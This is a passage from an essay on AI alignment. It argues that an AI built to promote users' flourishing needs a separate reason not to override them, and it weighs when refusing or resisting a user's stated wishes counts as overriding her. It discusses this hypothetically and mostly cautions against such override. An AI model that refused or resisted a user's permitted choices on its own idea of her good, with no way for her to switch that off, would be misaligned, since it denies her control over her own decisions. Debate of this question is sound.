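A developer that builds AI to promote people's flourishing, as *Positive Alignment* proposes, has even more need of a separate reason not to override them. That goal covers nearly all of a user's choices, including how she spends her evenings and whom she trusts, while the goal of avoiding harm covers far fewer. Whether the system may resist what she says she wants depends largely on how it resists. OpenAI and Anthropic already allow their models to argue with users. If the system refuses, the developer has to say whose idea of flourishing it uses and whether she can turn the resistance off. The system is overriding her if she can't turn it off, but if she can, the arrangement is similar to the investor's own January instruction to refuse transfers to friends.
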